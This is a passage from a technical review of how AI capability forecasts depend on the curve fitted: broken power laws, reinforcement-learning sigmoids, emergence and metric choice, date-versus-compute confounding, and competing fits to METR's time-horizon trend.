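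- dᵢ is the amount of compute at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in steepness at that break.
- fᵢ is the width of the break, with small values giving a sharp corner.

With a single break, the bracket is close to 1 when C is far below d₁, so the log-log slope is −c₀. When C is far above d₁, the bracket is close to (C/d₁)^(−c₁), and the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). At C = d₁, the slope is halfway between these two values. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens over about 1.9·f₁ tenfold steps of compute. If f₁ = 0.1, that is about a fifth of a tenfold step, so a forecaster with one model per tenfold step could easily miss the bend.

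If c₀ is zero, the curve starts flat, as a benchmark score does while models perform at chance. If c₀ and c₀ + c₁ have opposite signs, the curve changes direction. Caballero and colleagues use this shape to model double descent, in which performance temporarily gets worse as scale increases. If there is one break, c₀ = 0 and c₁·f₁ = 1, the curve is an ordinary logistic in log compute.

This flexibility weakens the evidence from a close fit. The formula starts with three parameters, and each break adds three more. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks it can match any smooth curve in one variable, but they argue that few breaks are usually necessary and that the formula extrapolates well.

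*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models pretraining loss as a floor plus two power laws with different exponents, which is simpler than Caballero and colleagues' formula. If both power-law terms are positive, the log-log slope can only get shallower as compute grows, whereas Caballero and colleagues' curve can bend either way.

### Reinforcement learning: a sigmoid that can look like a line

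After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the share of problems solved, R, as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. In log C, this is again a logistic curve.

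In the largest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The curve fitted to scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had an estimated ceiling of 0.645. The later scores followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

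A power law approaching a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, did much worse than the sigmoid. Fitted to the same scores, it put the ceiling at 1.0, but that estimate fell to 0.74 when the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The sigmoid's estimate stayed at 0.645. The two formulas behave the same way at very high compute, so they differ mainly in the earlier part of the run.

The ceiling depends on the model and training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger models and longer answers raised it. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61 with an early version of their method. Forecasters would therefore be wrong to treat one run's ceiling as a limit on AI progress.

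Over a shorter range, a straight line in log compute can fit as well as a logistic curve. Between 0.35 and 0.65, the logistic function stays within 0.005 of the tangent at its midpoint, but by the time the curve reaches 0.90, the tangent is at 1.05.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They fitted both a line and a sigmoid to the first 200 training steps. Both forms had an average R² above 0.99, so the early data gave little basis for choosing between them. They continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

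The difference between the two runs means that a line can be a reasonable choice even when a ceiling must exist. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with its local straight-line approximation because its runs were too short to estimate the ceiling reliably. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark as reinforcement learning continued.

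### Are thresholds in the model or in the metric?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", where small language models score near chance on a task but models above some size do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the choice of metric, because nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent emergence, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

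*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a hidden score rises linearly with the logarithm of scale, and a benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a cutoff. The benchmark result jumps from 0 to 1, although nothing abrupt has happened in the model.

Requiring a long answer to be entirely correct has a similar effect. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, its chance of getting ten independent tokens all right is 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and then 34.9%. A forecaster who records whole answers therefore sees a threshold, even though token accuracy rises in a straight line.

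Critics accept that this happens but deny that it explains every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examines two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also criticises Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion for emergence because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not have met it.

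Even a continuous measure can exaggerate a jump. The probability of a correct answer is the exponential of its log-probability, so a steady improvement in log-probability can look like a sudden rise in probability. Measuring the loss directly avoids this problem. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and recorded the largest loss on any token of the answer. The results still fell into two clusters. If each run either learns a skill or fails to, a smooth rise in average accuracy may partly reflect a growing share of successful runs.

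*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. The researchers could produce a capability before it appeared naturally by altering a few attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model uses. This result is hard to explain by scoring alone.

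*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported thresholds but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and in internal representations. Researchers have not settled which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanisms.

If the metric creates the threshold in benchmark scores, forecasters may see steady progress on a continuous measure while the benchmark is still flat. If the model itself changes abruptly, rescaling the score may not remove the omitted nonlinear term.

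### The Remote Labor Index: a bounded score leaves its floor

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast a bounded score can rise once it is above its minimum. The benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, half of which took a human professional more than 11.5 hours. Its main score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

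In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. A line fitted to the scores of the agents available in 2025 could hardly have predicted this, because all of those scores were between zero and 2.5%.

Two scores cannot determine the shape of the rise. A straight line through both, plotted against date, predicts 59% six months after the second score. A logistic curve with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100% predicts 76%. An exponential predicts 151%, which is impossible. The logistic forecast depends on its assumed ceiling, which could be below 100% if some projects remain out of reach.

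Mazeika and colleagues also compared agents directly with each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. These ratings could distinguish between agents that all completed almost no projects. On such a scale, a 2.5% success rate against human professionals corresponds to a gap of about 640 points, and a 41.3% rate to a gap of about 60. Elo can therefore measure progress before the main score starts to rise, though that progress may not be linear.

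### Where straight lines have held

Straight lines have fit some measures well. The closest match to the plain log-linear model is Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's composite of benchmark scores within a model family. Most of the other good fits are straight lines only on log-log axes.

The best-known scaling curve is for pretraining loss. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that researchers found in 2020 that loss followed a power law across several orders of magnitude of compute. The floor below which loss cannot fall affects the curve less among small models, because most of their loss is above it. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI successfully used a power law to predict GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models that used about a thousandth of the compute.

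| Measure | Axes | Range over which a line held |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Both logged | Several tenfold steps |
| −log(accuracy) on 12 benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues | Both logged | 3.3 tenfold steps for fitting, then 0.8 held out |
| Average −log(pass rate) on HumanEval, GPT-4 | Both logged | Forecast across about 3 tenfold steps |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues | Compute logged, score not | Almost 0.3 of a tenfold step beyond the fit |

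The first three measures have no worst possible score. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored at guessing level from their fit, which removed the part of the curve most likely to bend. The reinforcement-learning score has a ceiling, but its trend stayed linear only over a short range.

Even with a suitable transformation, a straight line often fits the data poorly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

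## Which predictors do AI forecasts rely on, and does the choice depend on the curve?

Most forecasters predict AI capability from training compute or release date. Some use parameter count, the amount of training data or a composite of other benchmarks. These quantities have risen together, so past data make it hard to choose between them. In theory, omitting a nonlinear term can change which predictor is chosen, but AI researchers have rarely tested whether it did. In the studies detailed enough to check, the choice of predictor often depended more on which models were included and how developers trained them.

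### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Arithmetic links some of the inputs. Since C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

A regression can include any two of log parameters, log training tokens and log compute, but not all three. In a family such as Llama 3.1, where every model trained on the same text, the number of training tokens is constant. Log parameters and log compute then differ only by a constant, so their effects cannot be separated using that family alone.

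Newer models tend to use more training compute because investment has risen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which adds 0.61 to log₁₀ C each year. If that growth were perfectly steady, a fit could attribute past gains to compute, release date or any mix of the two and match the data equally well.

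| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year from everything else | Past rise per year | Rise per year if compute grows only 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

After five years of slower growth in compute, the first and last rows would differ by more than ten points.

Only models that depart from the trend, such as small models released recently, can help separate the effects of date and compute. Forecasters interested in the best available systems often discard these models, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

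Researchers have already had to revise their view of how much parameters matter relative to data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured using extra compute mainly for larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the earlier error to small model sizes, a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and a parameter count that left out embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models, so leaving them out distorts log N most for those models and bends the fitted relation there. Curvature therefore probably contributed to the wrong ranking of parameters and data, along with the other two causes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance reduced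 the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models, if developers had been following the earlier rule.

### Date against compute in a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared date and compute most directly, testing six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two use a sigmoid to predict the score directly from either release date or log compute. The other four use an Elo rating or a principal component as an intermediate step, with the straight line and sigmoid described earlier.

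They used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. To make compute comparable, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that should reach the same loss. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

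| Intermediate step | From log compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecast, beating the best compute-based method by 2.3 points. But compute was slightly better when the sigmoid took the input directly. In a separate test that scored all models, not just frontier ones, compute had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date.

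The shape of the curve cannot explain why the ranking changes between the rows. If the first step is z = c·x + d and the second is σ(e·z + f), the combined forecast is

σ(ec·x + ed + f)

This is an ordinary sigmoid in x, the same form the direct method uses. The methods differ only in the data that determine its position and steepness. The direct method used only frontier models, while the two-step methods fitted their sigmoid to all available models.

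The difference between the two tests more plausibly comes from which models they score. A small model released in 2024 may perform far below the frontier, so its release date predicts its score poorly, while its compute reflects its size. Among frontier models, release date has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more compute.

The 2.3-point lead for date is weak evidence. Pimpale and colleagues selected the frontier separately for each input, so the date and compute methods may not have been scored on the same models. There were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also had a practical reason to use date for their final forecasts, since most leading developers no longer publish training compute.

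All six methods assume a sigmoid in the input, so the backtest does not show whether another curve would have changed the ranking. It might have, but this is an inference from the general theory.

### When release date stands in for training practice

Newer models often score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, traced this to developers increasingly training their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks use, such as multiple-choice questions, without necessarily including the test questions themselves. A forecaster unaware of this might credit better algorithms, or suspect that date is making up for a badly fitted compute curve.

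They studied 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + error

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the level of log compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data and tested it again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

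| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the advantage by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. On ARC, a science test, newer and older models scored about the same when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to each possible answer, but the scores differed by 12 points when the same questions were presented in multiple-choice format.

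These experiments are strong evidence that release date was a proxy for an omitted variable, practice on the task. The fitted equation already included a threshold in compute, so release date was not a proxy for a missing threshold.

A straight line in log compute would have given almost the same answer for this set of models. This can be checked with the sizes and token counts that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list for the 56 models. Suppose that accuracy starts to rise at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gains 20 points with each further tenfold increase in compute, and does not depend on a model's age. A regression with a straight line in log compute and a newer-model term would then give newer models a false advantage of only 0.2 points. The error is small because older and newer models overlap widely in compute, so the newer-model term is almost unrelated to the omitted curvature.

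If the sample had included all the older models but only the nine newer ones above 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the same regression would have given newer models a false advantage of 5.3 points. That is most of the gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observed on MMLU. An analyst who compares large new models with older models of all sizes could mistake a threshold in compute for progress over time.

Training on the task also changed the curve. The table shows results for the older models on MMLU. The last column shows how well a straight line in log compute fits them.

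| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores start to rise (FLOP) | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Much of the threshold arose because small models could not handle the test format. Switching from accuracy to a continuous score did not remove the threshold. A forecaster who can retrain the models may therefore be able to remove most of an omitted nonlinear term without fitting a more flexible curve, although the forecast then applies to models retrained in the same way.

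### Model size and persuasion

In a study of political persuasion, model size looked unimportant once a second predictor was included. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. The open models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed 300 billion for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public. In an experiment with 25,982 people, they measured how far each message moved readers' opinions, compared with the opinions of people who read no message.

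Persuasive effect rose by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). Adding squared and cubed terms in log parameter count did not significantly improve the prediction.

The researchers then scored each message from 0 to 3 for task completion, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. When they added this score to the regression, the coefficient on size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The score remained a significant predictor.

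These two regressions imply different forecasts. The first predicts another 2.9 points from a model ten times larger. If task completion explains the whole effect, a larger model would add no points, because the frontier models already scored 3 out of 3.

Omitted curvature could partly explain why task completion displaced size as a predictor. The task-completion score rises with log size and levels off near its maximum, but the adjusted regression included log size only as a linear term. If persuasiveness also levels off with size, the bias formula implies that the score's coefficient would absorb some of that curvature. The failure of the squared and cubed terms counts against this explanation, but a sample of 24 models gives limited power to detect slight curvature. Fitting a smooth curve in size together with the task-completion score would test the explanation more directly.

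Size may still have an effect, even if the curve is correct. Larger models complete the task more reliably, so controlling for task completion may remove part of the effect of size. The researchers also caution that neither variable was randomly assigned, so some other difference between the models could explain the pattern.

A later study by an overlapping team did fit a smooth curve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom held conversations with language models. They related the persuasive effect of 17 models to log₁₀ of training compute. They gave some models identical chat training, while others had their developers' own post-training (the training that follows pretraining).

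| Models | Percentage points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

For each row, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation to compare the line with a generalised additive model, which lets the data determine a smooth curve. The curve was never significantly more accurate, so they kept the line.

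This is one of the few direct comparisons between a log-linear fit and a smooth curve in AI scaling data. It found no evidence that the line missed important curvature, but with so few models it could easily have failed to detect a small amount.

The training method mattered more than the choice between a line and a curve. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o with about the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points, while the line for all models predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. Developers did their own post-training on every model above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the data at the top of the range cannot show whether the effect of compute levels off or the models differ because of post-training.

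### Algorithmic progress that depends on compute

When a forecast includes both compute and date, analysts often interpret the date term as algorithmic progress, meaning that developers need less compute each year to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated this progress from historical data. Gundlach and colleagues report its estimate as a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They also cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

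Using a single rate of progress means assuming that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The 2024 analysis included a warning that this may be false, because some older designs are more efficient than newer ones at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training small LSTMs and small models of the transformer design that replaced them. They subtracted an estimated loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss for each design.

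The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. By contrast, removing several later improvements from the transformer made little difference to its exponent, so their benefit was roughly constant across the sizes tested.

The power laws show how a gap like this can look like continuing invention. If the excess losses are A₁·C^(−α₁) for the LSTM and A₂·C^(−α₂) for the transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(α₂/α₁) to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two:

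advantage ∝ C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If α₂ is larger than α₁, the advantage grows with compute even when nobody invents anything new. For example, if the exponent in this formula is 0.35 and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by 64% a year. A regression with separate straight-line terms for log compute and date cannot represent this, because the effect of the algorithm depends on compute. The regression may therefore credit date with gains that would stop if compute stopped growing.

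The measured rate also depends on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each token. The series improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as standard transformers, so its measured rate of progress against them is zero.

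Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models gives an estimated total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers and the later rebalancing of parameters and data account for 88% of this gain on a log scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

The experiments support the claim that the gain from transformers depends on scale, but the 2023 figure is much less certain. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so the calculation extends two fitted power laws far beyond the data, and better tuning of the LSTMs could change their slope. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. They did not refit the historical data to let the effect of algorithms vary with compute, so it is still an inference that compute explains most of the apparent trend over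 time.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from time horizons instead of loss. Their calculation is

growth in algorithms = (growth in time horizon ÷ slope) − growth in compute

where each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm, and the slope comes from a log-log fit of time horizon to compute. With a slope of about 0.45, they found that algorithms multiply the value of each unit of compute by about 3.5 a year. The 95% interval is very wide, from 1.9 to 37.

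A modest error in the slope changes this estimate considerably. Assuming that the time horizon doubles every 207 days and compute grows 4.2-fold a year approximately reproduces their result. With the same growth rates, a slope 20% lower implies algorithmic progress of 6.9-fold a year, and a slope 20% higher implies 2.3-fold. Any curvature that affects the slope therefore changes how much progress is attributed to algorithms.

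### What happens when compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast shows the difference between extrapolating a trend over time and over compute. Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would then reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than the date trend implies, compared with four years later for 50% reliability. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

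The compute forecast itself also depends on the curve. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues replaced their straight log-log relation with one that could bend:

log horizon = constant + β·(C^ρ − 1)/ρ

As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line in log compute. When ρ is negative, the slope falls as compute grows. The best-fitting ρ was negative, and allowing the curve to bend raised the share of variation explained from 0.949 to 0.972, after accounting for differences in level between model families and benchmarks. The contribution of algorithms was then re-estimated so that the model still matched past progress.

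With the extra curvature, the forecast slowdown delayed a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two, even though the curvature made little difference within the data. The evidence for the curvature is weak, since it comes from 30 data points in only two model families.

If growth in training compute slowed from 4.1-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 320 days instead of every 207, even with a constant slope. Over three years, it would grow about 11-fold, compared with 39-fold if the date trend continued.

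The link between compute and time horizon weakens slightly if human researchers also drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their model does not allow for AI systems speeding up research by doing more of it themselves, which could keep time horizons growing faster than would be expected from compute alone.

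## What happened when different curves were fitted to AI time horizons?

METR's time-horizon trend is the best-known log-linear forecast of AI progress. Other researchers have fitted different curves to its data and reached very different forecasts. METR's line reaches a horizon of one working month around 2029, while a sigmoid fitted to nearly the same set of AI models levels off at about three and a half hours.

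### Two straight lines behind one chart

METR builds its chart in two stages, and each stage assumes a straight line. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, which take a skilled person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. For each system, they then fitted a logistic regression of success on task length:

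P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of success are a straight line in log t. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With natural logarithms and β = 0.86, a system with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task. This is close to the measured results, where 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

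The second stage fits a straight line to log h as a function of release date. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A long forecast depends far more on the slope than on the level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, a one-month horizon (167 working hours) arrives 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

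Kwa and colleagues kept to two parameters because they had only 12 frontier models, the fit was close and the trend showed no sign of levelling off. They also tried fitting a straight line to the unlogged time horizons and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new estimates, gives a further reason to avoid fitting a logistic curve against date. When the data cover only the left side of such a curve, small changes in the measurements can produce wildly different ceilings.

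Early evidence suggested that any nonlinear term missing from the log-linear fit would make the curve steeper over time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, lay significantly above the line (p = 0.006). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, though the fit was slightly less linear. Each recent window contains few models, so these differences could partly be noise.

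### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the second straight line. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ·σ(δ₁·date + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, after which growth in hours per year slows, came out at 6 June 2025. METR's data had therefore already passed the midpoint, if the sigmoid was right.

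The inflection date also gives the ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its maximum there. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Half the ceiling is therefore about 103 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a richer model, in which a base model's capability and its reasoning ability multiply each other:

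h = γ₁·b(date)·[1 + γ₂·r(date)·R]

R is 1 for systems that were trained to reason through a problem before answering and have that ability switched on, and 0 for the rest. The functions b and r describe how base capability and reasoning improve over time. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and B-splines for both, and compared the errors with those of the simpler curves.

| Curve | What the fit optimises | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
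|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | Squared error in the horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | Likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the log of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, B-splines | Likelihood of task results, with smoothing priors | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | Likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

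The typical miss is the square root of the mean squared error. It must be in minutes, because a typical miss of five hours would be longer than every horizon in the data.

### Why the errors do not rank the shapes

The simple sigmoid has by far the smallest error in the table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. METR's exponential was fitted by minimising errors in log-horizon, and the three base-and-reasoning models were fitted by maximising the likelihood of the successes and failures on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that all the errors are in-sample.

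The table shows that comparing these errors can be misleading. Setting γ₂ to zero in the exponential version of the base-and-reasoning model leaves a plain exponential in date, the same form as METR's. The larger model can therefore match METR's curve arbitrarily closely, and its best fit could not be worse if both were fitted by the same criterion. Yet its reported error is more than eight times as large. Similarly, the B-spline version's error is not evidence against flexible curves, because that version was not fitted to minimise squared error in minutes.

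Squared error in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so a 10% miss adds about 12.5 to the mean squared error over 15 models. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and a curve that predicted 20 seconds, ten times too high, would add less than 0.01.

Under this weighting, a curve can have a low mean squared error and still miss the early models by large factors, as a rough reconstruction of the simple sigmoid shows. With a midpoint of 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 206 minutes and an initial growth rate of 0.78% a day, the curve stays within about ten minutes of every horizon, and its mean squared error is close to the reported 27. It fits the models from 2024 and 2025 well, but it puts GPT-4 at about 20 seconds, compared with an estimated horizon of about four minutes. It puts GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second, which is too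 low by a factor of about 10,000.

Measuring errors in log-horizon introduces a different bias. A two-second miss on a two-second horizon counts as much as a two-hour miss on a two-hour horizon, so models from 2019 and 2020 help determine the forecast for 2029. A forecaster who cares mainly about the next few models might reasonably give the old ones less weight, which is a reason to fit a recent window on the log scale. Squared error in minutes is still not a good criterion for a quantity that has grown several-thousandfold.

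The log scale also shows a difference in shape that the error table does not. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is highest at the start and then only falls. The simple sigmoid therefore bends downwards from the beginning on METR's log-scale chart, whereas growth in the measured horizons sped up after 2023.

### What the reasoning indicator adds

The base-and-reasoning model can reproduce that acceleration because the indicator R adds a second source of growth. Taking logarithms makes its role clearer:

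log h = log γ₁ + log b(date) + R·log(1 + γ₂·r(date))

The last term is zero for models without reasoning and positive for models with it. None of the seven models released before September 2024 has reasoning, and at least six of the eight released from then on have it. The reasoning indicator is therefore nearly the same as an indicator for release since September 2024. When it is added to a regression on date, it can absorb a change in the trend whether or not reasoning caused the change.

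Reasoning probably caused some of it, but the data do not show how much because METR observes only the combined horizon for reasoning models. The horizons would be the same whether the base curve flattened while reasoning improved quickly or kept rising while reasoning improved slowly. Which of these the fit produces depends mainly on the shapes assumed for b and r.

The fitted inflection dates reflect this weakness. The base component's inflection falls on 21 November 2024, a month after the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last model in the data that clearly lacks reasoning. The reasoning component's inflection falls on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the newest model. Testing the same systems with reasoning switched on and off would provide much better evidence on the two components than fitting another curve to their product.

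Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows more slowly as each component levels off, and flattens after the last. This coherently explains how a series of separate technologies could look like one long exponential. But the percentage growth rate in the simplified version only falls, so explaining the recent acceleration requires something else, such as a new component that arrives partway through.

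### The forecasts against later horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model with an estimated horizon above the simple sigmoid's ceiling of three and a half hours. METR published its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, before the 9 February 2026 date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so that result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

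Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, was a stronger test. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The table compares this estimate with three forecasts for that month. The first starts from Kwa and colleagues' central forecast of a one-month horizon in mid-2029 and works backward, halving the horizon every 207 days. The second uses the reconstructed sigmoid. The third starts from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 and applies Greenblatt's doubling time for 2025.

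| Source of the estimate | 50% horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's 2019–2025 trend | 2.6 hours |
| Simple sigmoid | 3.0 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days from GPT-5 | 5.8 hours |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The long-run exponential and the sigmoid both missed the recent acceleration, and their forecasts fell below the interval by similar amounts. The sigmoid was about to flatten, but over a few months that hardly mattered. The faster exponential's forecast fell just inside the interval. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged task suite, so some of the gap may come from the change of tasks. Even so, the simple sigmoid can never reach the interval, because its ceiling is below the interval's lower bound.

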